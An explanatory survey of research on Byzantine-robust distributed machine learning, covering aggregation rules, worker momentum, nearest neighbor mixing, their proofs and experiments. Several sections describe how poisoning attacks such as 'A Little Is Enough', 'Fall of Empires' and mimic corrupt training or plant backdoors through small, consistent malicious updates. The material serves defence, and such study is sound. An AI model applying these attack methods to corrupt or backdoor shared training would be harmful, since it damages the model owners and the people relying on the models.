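# Rachid Guerraoui's research on momentum and data heterogeneity in Byzantine-robust learning

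## Training a shared model when some machines send false updates

Byzantine-robust learning is the study of how to train one machine learning model on many computers when some of them send wrong information. In *Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer* (2023), Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot define the problem as designing distributed algorithms that still produce an accurate model when some participants hold corrupt data or run on machines that misbehave arbitrarily.

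The term "Byzantine" comes from a thought experiment that Lamport, Shostak and Pease published in 1982. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, who wrote several of the papers in this field with Guerraoui, retold it in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning*. Three generals besiege a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. One of them is corrupt and promises an attack to one colleague and a retreat to the other. Even if the two loyal generals tell each other what they heard, neither can work out who lied. Computer scientists have since called a machine Byzantine if it may behave in any way, either through a fault or because an attacker controls it.

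Rachid Guerraoui has been a professor of computer science at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, since 1999. Academia Europaea's *Rachid Guerraoui* lists him as director of its Distributed Computing Laboratory. He studies distributed computing, or how multiple machines can work on one problem. He told ACM (2025) that part of this work concerns protocols that keep a service correct when some of its machines crash or come under a hacker's control.

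Machine learning became a problem of this kind when models outgrew single computers. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, an early paper from Guerraoui's group, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) cited reports that Google had trained an image classifier on 16,000 processors in 2012, and noted that spreading a computation over more machines raises the risk of failure. The causes are often ordinary. In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) list software bugs, hardware faults and corrupt datasets alongside hijacking by an adversary. In federated learning, where phones or hospitals keep their data and send only updates, the operator does not own the machines. In EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without Trusted Data* (2025), Guerraoui asks whether one can build trustworthy AI "without trusting any individual source of data".

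Distributed computing already had a standard remedy, state machine replication, in which several machines run the same computation and agree on the result. Blanchard and colleagues explained why it works poorly for machine learning. If every machine repeats the same heavy calculation on the same data, the saving from dividing the work is lost. If the machines only agree on a proposed update, they cannot check that the proposer computed it correctly from real data. Replication can still protect the one machine that coordinates the training, which the theory assumes is reliable, but the others need a different defence.

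### One round of training

A model is a vector θ of d numbers, its parameters, and a loss function Q(θ) measures how badly it performs. The gradient ∇Q(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. In the server-worker setting a central server holds the model and n workers do most of the calculating. At the start of round t the server broadcasts the current model θₜ to all the workers. Each worker draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch and returns the result. This is a stochastic gradient: a noisy estimate of the true gradient, correct on average, whose noise has a variance of at most σ². The server then averages the n vectors it has received and takes a step of size γₜ against the average:

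θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γₜ · (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n

The procedure, distributed stochastic gradient descent, repeats this for thousands of rounds. The usual goal is to find a stationary point, a model at which the gradient is zero, because finding the lowest point of a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, may be computationally infeasible.

Up to f of the n workers may be Byzantine, and the server does not know which. The theory assumes that they are controlled by an adversary who knows the server's procedure, sees the vectors of all the honest workers and can coordinate the vectors the Byzantine workers send. Few real faults involve that much knowledge, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee that holds under it also covers crashed processes and broken sensors.

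### Replacing the average

Suppose the model has one parameter and there are ten workers. Nine send the gradient 1, and one sends −99. The mean is −9, so the server moves the parameter nine times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. The median is 1, so using it instead of the mean would give the correct update.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can force the server to adopt any vector if the server combines the workers' vectors linearly, with a non-zero weight on each. Giving some workers less weight does not help unless the server knows which ones to distrust, and then it could ignore them. Any defence therefore needs a non-linear aggregation rule to turn the workers' n vectors into one update.

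Vectors have no natural order, unlike single numbers, so there are several reasonable ways to define the middle of a group of them. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of all the first coordinates, then of all the second coordinates, and so on. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest.

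The geometric median works on whole vectors and is the point whose total distance to all of them is smallest. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), Chen, Su and Xu had the server average the gradients in groups and then take the geometric median of the group averages. They note that minimising the squared distances instead gives the plain mean again. One remote vector has so much pull on the mean because the distances are squared.

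Krum, a rule by Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, selects one of the vectors that the workers sent. It scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the vector with the lowest score. It ignores remote vectors because, if it counted distances to all the others, two Byzantine workers could defeat it together. One would send a remote vector to shift the centre of the group, and the other would send a vector at the shifted centre. The original version requires 2f + 2 < n. A slightly adapted version in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses the n − f nearest vectors and works for any f below n/2.

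Selecting one vector loses the noise reduction that comes from averaging over many workers. MultiKrum instead averages the several lowest-scoring vectors, and practitioners clearly prefer it, though its theory has lagged behind its use. Damaskinos and colleagues proved a guarantee of the 2017 type for it, but only Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, bounded its error in the stronger sense that the field has since adopted.

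All of these rules need more than half of the workers to be honest, and no cleverer rule could do without that. Take ten workers, five of whom send 1 while the other five send −1. If the first five are honest the right answer is 1, and if the other five are honest it is −1, yet the server receives exactly the same messages in both cases. Whatever it outputs is wrong by at least 1 in one of them, and replacing 1 by a million makes the error as large as one likes. Bareilles and colleagues state the general result: a rule can have a bounded error, relative to the spread of the honest vectors, only if n − 2f > 0. (The three generals cannot tolerate even one traitor in three, but they have to reach agreement among themselves, with no trusted server in the middle.)

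### The condition behind the early guarantees

If most machines are honest, the median of all the values sent lies between two honest values. But if the honest values run from −5 to 7 and average 1, a median of −5 would meet this condition and still move the model in the wrong direction. To show that the median is useful for training, the early papers had to assume that the honest values lie close together.

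Blanchard and colleagues formalized this requirement by calling a rule Byzantine-resilient if its expected output has a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, and if its higher moments are bounded. They proved that Krum's expected output lies within a distance r of the true gradient, where r is proportional to the spread of the honest gradients. This guarantees a positive inner product only if r is smaller than the length of the true gradient.

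El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, a preprint of March 2020, wrote the condition in terms of the honest gradients' variance and the length of their expected value. For Krum it reads:

2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] · variance < length²

For the coordinate-wise median it is simpler:

(n − f) · variance < length²

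The conditions for Krum and the median both limit the variance-norm ratio, which is the variance of an honest gradient divided by the squared length of its expected value. With n = 25 workers and f = 5 of them Byzantine, the fraction in Krum's condition is (90 + 475)/13, or about 43.5. Adding n − f = 20 and doubling gives about 127, so the variance must stay below about 1/127 of the squared length. An honest gradient may therefore typically differ from its expected value by no more than about 9% of that value's length. The median's limit on the ratio is 1/20, which allows a typical difference of about 22%. With f = 11, the most that Krum allows among 25 workers, Krum's factor rises from 127 to 3,438.

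A worker can reduce the variance of its gradient estimates by using a larger batch, and Blanchard and colleagues said that this would meet the condition "to a certain extent". But the gradient shrinks as training approaches a stationary point, while the noise from sampling may not. A batch size that satisfies the condition in the first rounds can therefore fail to satisfy it later.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured how often the condition held. They trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 51 workers, and a larger one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 25 workers. Either about a quarter or nearly half of the workers were Byzantine. The server used Krum (in its averaging form), the coordinate-wise median or Bulyan, a rule that combines the two. Of the 440 runs, 400 were under attack, and in 394 of those Krum's condition never held. In the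 other six, neither condition held for more than 4 of the 3,000 steps. The variance was often between ten and a hundred times too high. Variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so reducing it enough on CIFAR-10, where each gradient used 50 images, would take batches of roughly 500 to 5,000.

The condition is sufficient for the proof, but a rule may do well without it, so the rules did not necessarily fail in the 394 runs. One of the two attacks in these experiments had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 when about a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. When nearly half were, the same attack held the model's best accuracy to about 10% under Krum, which is what guessing achieves with ten classes, and to about 20% under the median. The measurements show that the theorems applied to almost none of this training, whether it went well or badly.

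### Two attacks inside the gap

Both attacks date from 2019 and come from outside Guerraoui's group. Each relies on honest gradients varying widely enough for a harmful vector to fit among them.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that Byzantine workers can do damage with small changes to their updates, if they make them consistently and across many parameters. Existing defences looked for large deviations because they assumed an attacker needed them. The small changes lie well within the ordinary disagreement between honest workers, so a rule that removes outliers has no basis for removing them. With 20% of the workers corrupt, the attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%. It could also plant a backdoor, a hidden response to inputs of the attacker's choice, without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs. The attack did not require an adversary that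 sees everything, as the theory assumes, because the corrupt workers could estimate the spread of honest updates from their own data.

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) attacked the direction of the training step. Many guarantees bounded the distance between the server's output and the true gradient, but when the true gradient is short, an output can be close to it and still point the opposite way. This becomes easier late in training, when the gradient is small relative to the noise. They proved that the coordinate-wise median and Krum can both fail this way, and proposed that a definition of robustness require the output to have a non-negative inner product with the true gradient.

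That demand was less new than their paper suggests, since the 2017 definition already included a positive inner product, and Krum provably satisfies that requirement whenever its variance condition holds. The weak point was this condition, so researchers could either find rules whose guarantees hold when the honest vectors are more spread out, or make those vectors agree more closely before the server combines them.

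### Why honest workers disagree

Honest workers send different vectors for two reasons, which require different remedies. One is sampling noise. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, model each honest gradient as the true gradient plus a random term that is zero on average. When workers draw from the same pool of data, their gradients differ only because they drew different examples. Averaging reduces these differences, and a batch four times as large halves the typical error. A worker can also average its own past gradients with almost no extra computation, which is the idea behind worker momentum.

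The other reason is data heterogeneity. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, their gradients will differ even when each hospital uses every record it has. Suppose the exact gradients in some coordinate are 3 and −1. Averaging over more batches or rounds only brings each hospital's estimate closer to its own exact gradient. The target also changes, because the server now looks for a stationary point of the honest workers' average loss. The gradient of that loss in this coordinate is 1, a value neither hospital would send.

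The early guarantees avoided this problem by assuming that all honest workers draw data from the same distribution. Blanchard and colleagues listed biases in how data are distributed across machines among the practical causes of Byzantine failure, which made a worker with unusual data a fault for the server to withstand. If that worker is instead considered honest, a rule that discards its vector also discards information the model should learn from. Farhadkhani and colleagues left this case to future work in 2022. A year later, the group addressed it with nearest neighbor mixing, which averages each vector with those closest to it before the server aggregates them.

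## Momentum computed by the workers to reduce noise

Momentum is a standard addition to gradient descent. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the optimizer follows a running sum of all the gradients so far, in which older ones count for less:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + gₜ

The weight on past gradients, β, is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.9, a gradient from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as the newest one.

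In ordinary distributed training, the server can compute this sum by averaging the workers' gradients and adding the result to its own momentum, or each worker can keep its own momentum and the server can average the workers' momentums. Both procedures produce the same step because they only add vectors and multiply them by constants.

With a robust aggregation rule, the two procedures give different results. Take three workers, a model with one parameter, and β = ½. In the first round the workers' gradients are 0, 0 and 3, and in the second they are 3, 0 and 0. A server that takes the median of the gradients gets 0 both times, so its momentum is 0. If the workers keep the momentum instead, they send 3, 0 and 1.5 in the second round, and the median is 1.5. If the server takes the mean instead of the median, both procedures give 1.5.

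In their 2020 preprint, El-Mhamdi and colleagues proposed that the workers compute the momentum. When the server computes it, the aggregation rule is applied to noisy raw gradients, and any error that an attacker causes in the rule's output enters the running sum. Worker momentum reduces the noise before the rule is applied. Each worker must store one extra vector but sends no additional data.

### How a noisier sum can be a better signal

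The early guarantees for Krum and the median hold only if the variance-norm ratio is small. Worker momentum increases the variance, because it adds up the noise of many rounds. If the noise in different rounds is independent, the variances add:

variance of mₜ = σₜ² + β²σₜ₋₁² + β⁴σₜ₋₂² + …

But the true gradients add up too, and they can add up faster. Writing ∇ₜ for the true gradient in round t:

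squared length of the expected mₜ = ‖∇ₜ + β∇ₜ₋₁ + β²∇ₜ₋₂ + …‖²

Expanding the square gives the squared length of each gradient, weighted as in the variance, plus an inner product for every pair of rounds. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the sum of these inner products "straightness". It is positive when the gradients of different rounds mostly point the same way, and then the ratio falls.

The ideal case is a gradient that stays constant for many rounds. The weights 1 + β + β² + … add up to 1/(1 − β), so the squared length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − β)², while the variance grows by only 1/(1 − β²). The variance-norm ratio is therefore multiplied by

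(1 − β) / (1 + β)

At β = 0.9, the variance rises about fivefold and the squared length a hundredfold, so the ratio of variance to squared length falls 19-fold. At β = 0.99, it falls 199-fold. For the median with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, the condition allows honest gradients to differ from their expected value by typically about 22% of that value's length without momentum, and about 97% with β = 0.9.

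If the gradients of different rounds are at right angles to each other and equally long, momentum leaves the ratio of variance to squared length unchanged. Momentum can also raise the ratio. Suppose the true gradient changes sign every round, as it may when the model jumps back and forth across the bottom of a valley. The weights are then 1 − β + β² − …, which add up to 1/(1 + β). At β = 0.9, the squared length falls to less than a third of its value without momentum, while the variance still rises fivefold, so the ratio rises 19-fold.

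El-Mhamdi and colleagues warned that the benefit depends on a fairly straight path, and that the path may curve near a minimum. The gradient is also small there and the variance condition is hardest to meet, so the argument for momentum is weakest where the early guarantees most depend on reducing noise. Smaller steps reduce the problem, because the gradient of a smooth loss changes little when the model moves little.

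### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

The preprint compared server momentum with worker momentum under three aggregation rules, using the same 440 runs in which the variance condition almost never held. Computing momentum at the workers instead of the server improved accuracy under attack. The one exception was Krum under Fall of Empires, the attack on the direction of the step, when nearly half of the workers were Byzantine.

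El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) reported a larger set of experiments in the version that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They tested six rules against the two attacks of 2019, running 736 configurations with five random seeds each, for 3,680 runs in total. Whenever an attack lowered the model's best accuracy by at least 20% compared with a run without an attack, worker momentum raised it again. In more than 60% of those cases, it recovered at least 20%.

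These figures exclude configurations where the attack did little damage, which is reasonable for a measure of recovery. They also use the highest accuracy each model reached at any point in training, so a model that did well early and then deteriorated would still score well. The consistency of the gain across six quite different rules is stronger evidence than its size in any one configuration.

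This does not prove that training succeeds. The preprint's theorem concerns the variance-norm ratio of the vectors the server receives, and a lower ratio helps only if it falls far enough to satisfy the rule's condition round after round.

### Why the server needs some memory of the past

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) gave a convergence proof in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*. They also worked at EPFL, though not in Guerraoui's laboratory, and describe the two projects as independent. They write that Guerraoui and his coauthors observed a benefit from momentum in the ICLR paper but "provide no theoretical guarantees". This is accurate for convergence but slightly unfair to the result about the ratio.

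Their paper first explains why changing the aggregation rule alone cannot be enough. For every method that uses only the current round's vectors, without tracking which worker sent what earlier, there is a strongly convex problem, normally the easy case, that it cannot solve exactly. An error of order (f/n) · σ²/μ remains however long training runs, where μ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards. This happens because a small push hidden in the honest noise, as in the attack by Baruch and colleagues, accumulates if Byzantine workers repeat it every round.

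Momentum changes this because the noise in honest workers' gradients is independent from round to round and mostly cancels out, so a consistent push by Byzantine workers stands out after enough rounds. This works only if the same workers are Byzantine throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group could be Byzantine in each round, their lower bound would apply to every algorithm, including those with memory.

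They combined worker momentum with a new rule, centered clipping. The server starts from v, its output in the previous round, and computes

v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is the vector from worker i. If a vector lies further than τ from v, the server shortens the difference to length τ before averaging, so a single worker can shift the result by at most τ/n. The calculation takes time proportional to n, whereas Krum has to compare all pairs of vectors. It can also be repeated, with each result serving as the next starting point.

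With T the number of rounds, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over training, is of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + f/n) )

The 1/n term matches distributed training without any attack, and the f/n term is the additional error caused by the Byzantine workers. Both terms vanish as T grows. The paper described this as the first provably robust method for the standard stochastic setting, where the noise has bounded variance and the loss need not be convex. Earlier methods with memory needed a convex loss or noise that never exceeds a fixed bound.

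Farhadkhani and colleagues raised two objections to centered clipping in 2022. Its guarantee requires the Byzantine fraction to be below 1/9.7, or about 10%, which means no more than two workers out of 25. The server also has to know something about the noise in advance to set τ. The first objection identifies a real gap in the theory, though Karimireddy and colleagues had said they made no attempt to optimize their constants. They also tested centered clipping well beyond the guarantee, with 5 or 11 Byzantine workers out of 25, and it gave the best accuracy in almost every experiment. The second objection matters less in practice, because they tried values of τ from 0.1 to 1,000 and found the results stable.

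### Measuring an aggregation rule by λ

Farhadkhani and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covered many existing rules at once and held for any f below n/2. Their framework, RESAM (short for "resilient averaging of momentums"), keeps worker momentum and sets a single requirement for the server's rule F. For any n vectors, and any group S of n − f of them with average x̄_S:

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two vectors in S)

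The condition must hold for every possible group because the server cannot identify the honest workers. The distance between the server's output and the honest average can be at most λ, the resilience coefficient, times the largest distance between any two honest vectors. So if the honest workers all send the same vector, the server must output that vector. Unlike the early variance condition, this one does not involve the length of the gradient, so it does not become harder to satisfy near a stationary point.

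No rule can have a λ below f/(n − f). To see why, suppose n − f workers send 0 and the other f send 1. If the workers that sent 0 are the honest ones, they all agree, so the output must be 0. But the honest group might also consist of the f workers that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. The average of this group is f/(n − f) and the largest distance between two of its values is 1, so an output of 0 differs from the average by f/(n − f) times that distance.

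Minimum diameter averaging comes within a factor of two of this limit. The server chooses the group of n − f vectors with the smallest diameter, which is the largest distance between any two vectors in the group, and averages them. RESAM co-author Nirupam Gupta gave an example in a 2022 workshop talk, *Role of Momentum in Byzantine Resilience of Distributed Learning*. Five workers, two of them possibly Byzantine, send −1, 0, 1, 4 and 4. The trimmed mean drops the two largest and the two smallest values and outputs the remaining one, 1. Minimum diameter averaging picks −1, 0 and 1, because they span a distance of 2 and the next closest three, 1, 4 and 4, span 3. It outputs their average, 0.

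Its coefficient is 2f/(n − f). The chosen group and the honest group differ in at most f members. They share at least one vector, and the chosen group's diameter is no larger than the honest group's, so any vector in one group is within two honest diameters of any vector in the other. Replacing up to f members therefore changes the group's sum by at most 2f honest diameters, and dividing by n − f gives the bound.

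The table lists Gupta's values of λ for three rules, calculated for 25 workers. Krum here is the version that uses the n − f nearest vectors.

| Rule | λ | f = 5 | f = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − f) | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Minimum diameter averaging | 2f/(n − f) | 0.50 | 1.57 |
| Geometric median | 1 + (n − f)/√(n(n − 2f)) | 2.03 | 2.62 |
| Krum | 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) | 2.15 | 3.16 |

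With no Byzantine workers, minimum diameter averaging becomes the plain average and its λ is 0, while the bounds for the geometric median and Krum remain at 2. Those bounds reflect a real weakness, which Karimireddy and colleagues showed by training on handwritten digits with 16 honest workers and no attackers. Half of the images belonged to one class and a quarter to another, and each gradient came from a single image. Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median learned only those two classes and reached about 75% accuracy.

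### The balance in the proof

RESAM uses a running average in place of the running sum. In each round, honest worker i updates its momentum and sends it to the server:

mₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ = β · mₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ + (1 − β) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

The server applies F to all n vectors, multiplies the result by the step size γ, and subtracts it from the current model. After T rounds, it outputs one of the T models, chosen at random.

The factor 1 − β makes the weights add up to one. It scales the noise and the signal equally, so the variance-norm ratio is the same as before, but now the variance falls and a constant gradient keeps its length.

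A higher β brings the honest momentums closer together. The expected squared distance between two of them is at most a constant times (1 − β)σ², and at β = 0.99 the typical distance is about 14 times smaller than between two raw gradients. The rule's error is at most λ times the largest distance between honest momentums, so Byzantine workers can distort its output much less.

However, a higher β also makes the momentums out of date. They contain gradients from earlier models, so their average is no longer an unbiased estimate of the current gradient. Gupta gave the following bound, where Dₜ is the expected squared distance between the honest workers' average momentum and the true gradient:

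Dₜ ≤ β² · Dₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)² · σ²/(n − f) + (a term for how far the model has moved)

At β = 0.99, only about 2% of an old error disappears each round. The usual proof for gradient descent, which shows that the loss falls on average at every step, fails here because a step in an outdated direction can increase the loss.

Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore tracked a different quantity, the loss plus a multiple of Dₜ. Such a quantity, which a proof shows to shrink over time, is called a Lyapunov function. A round may increase the loss as long as it reduces the error in the momentum by enough to compensate. The two effects balance when

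β = √(1 − 24γL)

where L is the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the model moves. If γL is 0.001, β is about 0.988, and if γL is 0.0001, it is about 0.999. Smaller steps allow a longer memory because the old gradients stay relevant for longer. The formula thus deals with the problem of curved paths by tying the amount of momentum to the size of the steps.

With a suitable step size, the expected squared length of the gradient at the chosen model is of order

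√( (σ²/T) · ( 1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f) ) )

This bound halves when the number of rounds T quadruples, and it goes to zero as T goes to infinity. So if all workers draw from the same data, the error vanishes for any f below n/2 and any rule with a finite λ, including Krum and the medians. The proof assumes only that the loss is smooth and bounded below and that the noise has bounded variance.

The bound can get worse as the number of workers grows, even if the fraction of Byzantine workers stays the same. For minimum diameter averaging, λ²(n − f) equals 4f²/(n − f), which is 5 with 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 but 50 with 50 out of 250. The corresponding term in the earlier bound by Karimireddy and colleagues is f/n, or 0.2 in both cases (before a constant that reaches 4,000 for centered clipping). The difference arises because λ is defined relative to the largest distance between honest vectors,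 and the proof's bound on that distance grows with the number of workers. Gupta ended his talk by listing a better robustness condition as future work, and in 2023 the group introduced κ, which measures a rule's error relative to the honest vectors' variance rather than to the largest distance between them.

### Results and costs

Farhadkhani and colleagues compared training without momentum (β = 0) and with β = 0.99 in 7,560 runs under four attacks, including the two from 2019 and label flipping, in which Byzantine workers compute gradients from wrongly labelled examples. The aggregation rules were vulnerable without momentum and much more robust with it. Karimireddy and colleagues had already found on CIFAR-10 that momentum generally helped every rule they tested, most of all against the 2019 attacks. The agreement is useful because Karimireddy's group wrote its own code and proposed a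 rival rule.

The rule with the best λ is also the hardest to compute. A direct search for the group with the smallest diameter must check every way of leaving out f workers. With 25 workers, there are 53,130 ways to leave out 5 and almost 4.5 million ways to leave out 11. The server must repeat this search in every round. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean need only sorting, but their guarantees are weaker.

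Gupta also warned that momentum may not help when the workers' data differ greatly. In his bound on the distance between two honest workers' momentums, the differences between the workers' exact gradients accumulate over the rounds.

In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) extended worker momentum and robust aggregation to Muon, an optimizer that orthogonalizes each layer's momentum matrix before taking a step. They proved that the method converges up to an error that depends on how much the workers' data differ. With 5 of 25 workers Byzantine, the method reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that adapts to the training, compared with 88% without an attack.

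## Nearest neighbor mixing for workers with different data

Worker momentum averages out sampling noise but not data heterogeneity, because a worker's data stay the same from round to round. In *Fixing by Mixing*, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2023, Youssef Allouah, Guerraoui and four colleagues at EPFL quantified this. With worker momentum, the expected variance of the honest workers' vectors is at most

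3 · (1 − β)/(1 + β) · (1 + 1/(n − f)) · σ² + 3G²

where G measures how much the workers' data differ. Raising β from 0 to 0.99 makes the noise term 199 times smaller but does not change 3G².

The server therefore still receives honest vectors that lie far apart. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that the server cannot tell whether a worker with an unusual update is attacking or has valuable data that no other worker has.

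Most robust rules favor the majority, which can reduce accuracy even without an attacker. Karimireddy's group used 20 honest workers to train a model on a dataset of handwritten digits in which some digits were much rarer than others. When every worker had a similar mix of digits, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all reached about 98% accuracy. When the workers held different digits, accuracy fell to 90%, 80% and 83% respectively, because the models learned only the most common digits. The plain average stayed at almost 99%.

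The same paper introduced an attack called mimic, in which all the Byzantine workers copy one honest worker, giving that worker's data too much weight. No filter can detect the copies, because each is identical to a vector that an honest worker sent. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 and different data on each worker, accuracy was 93% with the plain average, but 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 37% with Krum, so the defences reduced accuracy far more than the attack did.

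### An error that no algorithm can avoid

G bounds how far the honest workers' exact gradients spread around their average. Write Qᵢ for the loss on worker i's data and Q_H for the honest workers' average loss. For every model θ:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q_H(θ)‖² ≤ G²

The sum runs over the honest workers. In the earlier example of two hospitals with exact gradients of 3 and −1, each gradient differs from the average by 2, so G is at least 2. If all workers have the same data, G can be 0.

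Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when data differ this much, no algorithm can guarantee an error below order (f/n)G². The error is the squared length of the gradient of Q_H at the final model.

To see why, suppose that n − f workers report gradients of a loss with its minimum at 0, and the other f report gradients of a loss with its minimum at z. If those f workers are Byzantine, the right model is 0. But they may be honest, and f of the workers in the larger group may be Byzantine. The right model is then f/(n − f) · z. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer must be wrong in at least one of them. With z as far from 0 as G allows, Allouah and colleagues calculate that the error in one of the cases is at least

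¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²

With 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, this is G²/9. More rounds or larger batches cannot reduce it, because the derivation already uses exact gradients.

### Measuring an aggregation rule by κ

To find out which rules reach this floor, Allouah and colleagues introduced the robustness coefficient κ. A rule F has coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them with average x̄_S,

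‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where the sum runs over the group S. The squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors.

λ is based on the largest distance between honest vectors, which a single unusual worker can determine, while κ is based on the variance, where that worker is only one of n − f. A bound on κ also gives a bound on λ of √(κ/2), because the variance is half the average squared distance between two vectors in the group. For the coordinate-wise median with 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, this lowers the proven λ from about 4.7 for large models to 2.0.

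The bucketing paper has its own criterion, which limits a rule's expected squared error to c · (f/n) · ρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between any two honest vectors. A rule with coefficient κ satisfies this criterion with c = κn/(2f). The condition on κ is stricter in that it must hold for every set of vectors, not just on average.

The example of zeros and ones that gave the limit for λ also shows that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). This limit on κ approaches zero as the Byzantine fraction does, but the κ of Krum, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median does not. Suppose 500 honest workers send −1, another 500 send 1, and a single Byzantine worker also sends 1. All three rules output 1, the majority value. The honest values have average 0 and variance 1, so the κ of these rules must be at least 1, about a thousand times the limit. The trimmed mean drops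 one value at each end and outputs about 0.001. Its κ is of order f/n, provided f/n stays a fixed margin below one half.

### How the mixing works

Nearest neighbor mixing (NNM) is a step that the server performs before it applies one of these rules:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of the n vectors.
2. For each vector, find the n − f vectors nearest to it, counting the vector itself.
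3. Replace each vector with the average of those n − f vectors.
4. Apply the aggregation rule to the n averages.

The server has no trusted vector of its own to use as a centre, so it mixes around every worker's vector, including those from Byzantine workers. Computation time grows with the square of the number of workers, n², as it does for Krum, and linearly with the number of parameters.

Suppose four honest workers send 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the right answer is their average, 1, and one Byzantine worker sends 100. The median of the five values is 0. NNM first replaces each value with the average of the four values nearest to it, including itself. Each honest value becomes the average of 0, 0, 0 and 4, which is 1, and the Byzantine value becomes the average of 100, 4, 0 and 0, which is 26. The median is now 1, so the data of the worker that sent 4 count in full.

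If the Byzantine worker sends −1 instead, the median is still 0. But −1 is closer to the zeros than 4 is, so NNM replaces each 0 with the average of −1, 0, 0 and 0, which is −0.25. The 4 becomes 1, the −1 becomes −0.25, and the median is −0.25. NNM has made the answer slightly worse, so a Byzantine value close to most of the honest ones can still do harm. The server cannot detect the error from these values, because −0.25 would be exactly right if the worker that sent 4 were the Byzantine one.

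This example also shows the two effects that the proof must balance. Mixing reduces the variance of the honest workers' values from 3 to about 0.3, but it moves their average from 1 to about 0.06. Allouah and colleagues bound both effects together. The n − f neighbours of an honest vector differ from the n − f honest vectors in at most f members, and any Byzantine neighbour must be at least as close as the honest vector it displaced. It follows that the variance after mixing, plus the squared shift of the average, is at most 8f/(n − f) times the original variance. If the rule alone has coefficient κ, then the rule with NNM has a coefficient κ′ of at most

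κ′ ≤ 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

For any rule whose κ stays below a constant, κ′ is thus of order f/n, the best possible order.

### What the guarantees cover

Allouah and colleagues proved two convergence results. In the simpler setting, every honest worker computes the exact gradient on all its data in each round. After T rounds, the server returns the model at which the aggregated gradient was shortest, and the error is at most

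4κG² + 4L · (Q_H(θ₀) − Q*)/T

where L is the smoothness constant, θ₀ the starting model and Q* the lowest possible value of the honest loss. With NNM, κ′ takes the place of κ, and the error floor has the unavoidable order (f/n)G². The result is deterministic, so it holds in every run.

Exact gradients take a lot of computation, so the other result covers workers that use small batches and momentum. It bounds the expected error by a constant term, 36κG², plus terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. Because the bound is on the expected error, a single run may do worse. The result also improves on RESAM, whose bound grew with the number of workers even when the Byzantine fraction stayed the same. The proven κ of all these rules depends only on that fraction.

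The error floor is optimal in how it scales with f/n and G, but the constants are large. The table shows the proven coefficients for two cases, with the NNM columns calculated from the lemma.

| Rule | Proven κ | f = 4, n = 17 | with NNM | f = 5, n = 100 | with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 3.9 | 11.9 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
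| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 8.3 | 23.0 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8.7 | 23.8 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

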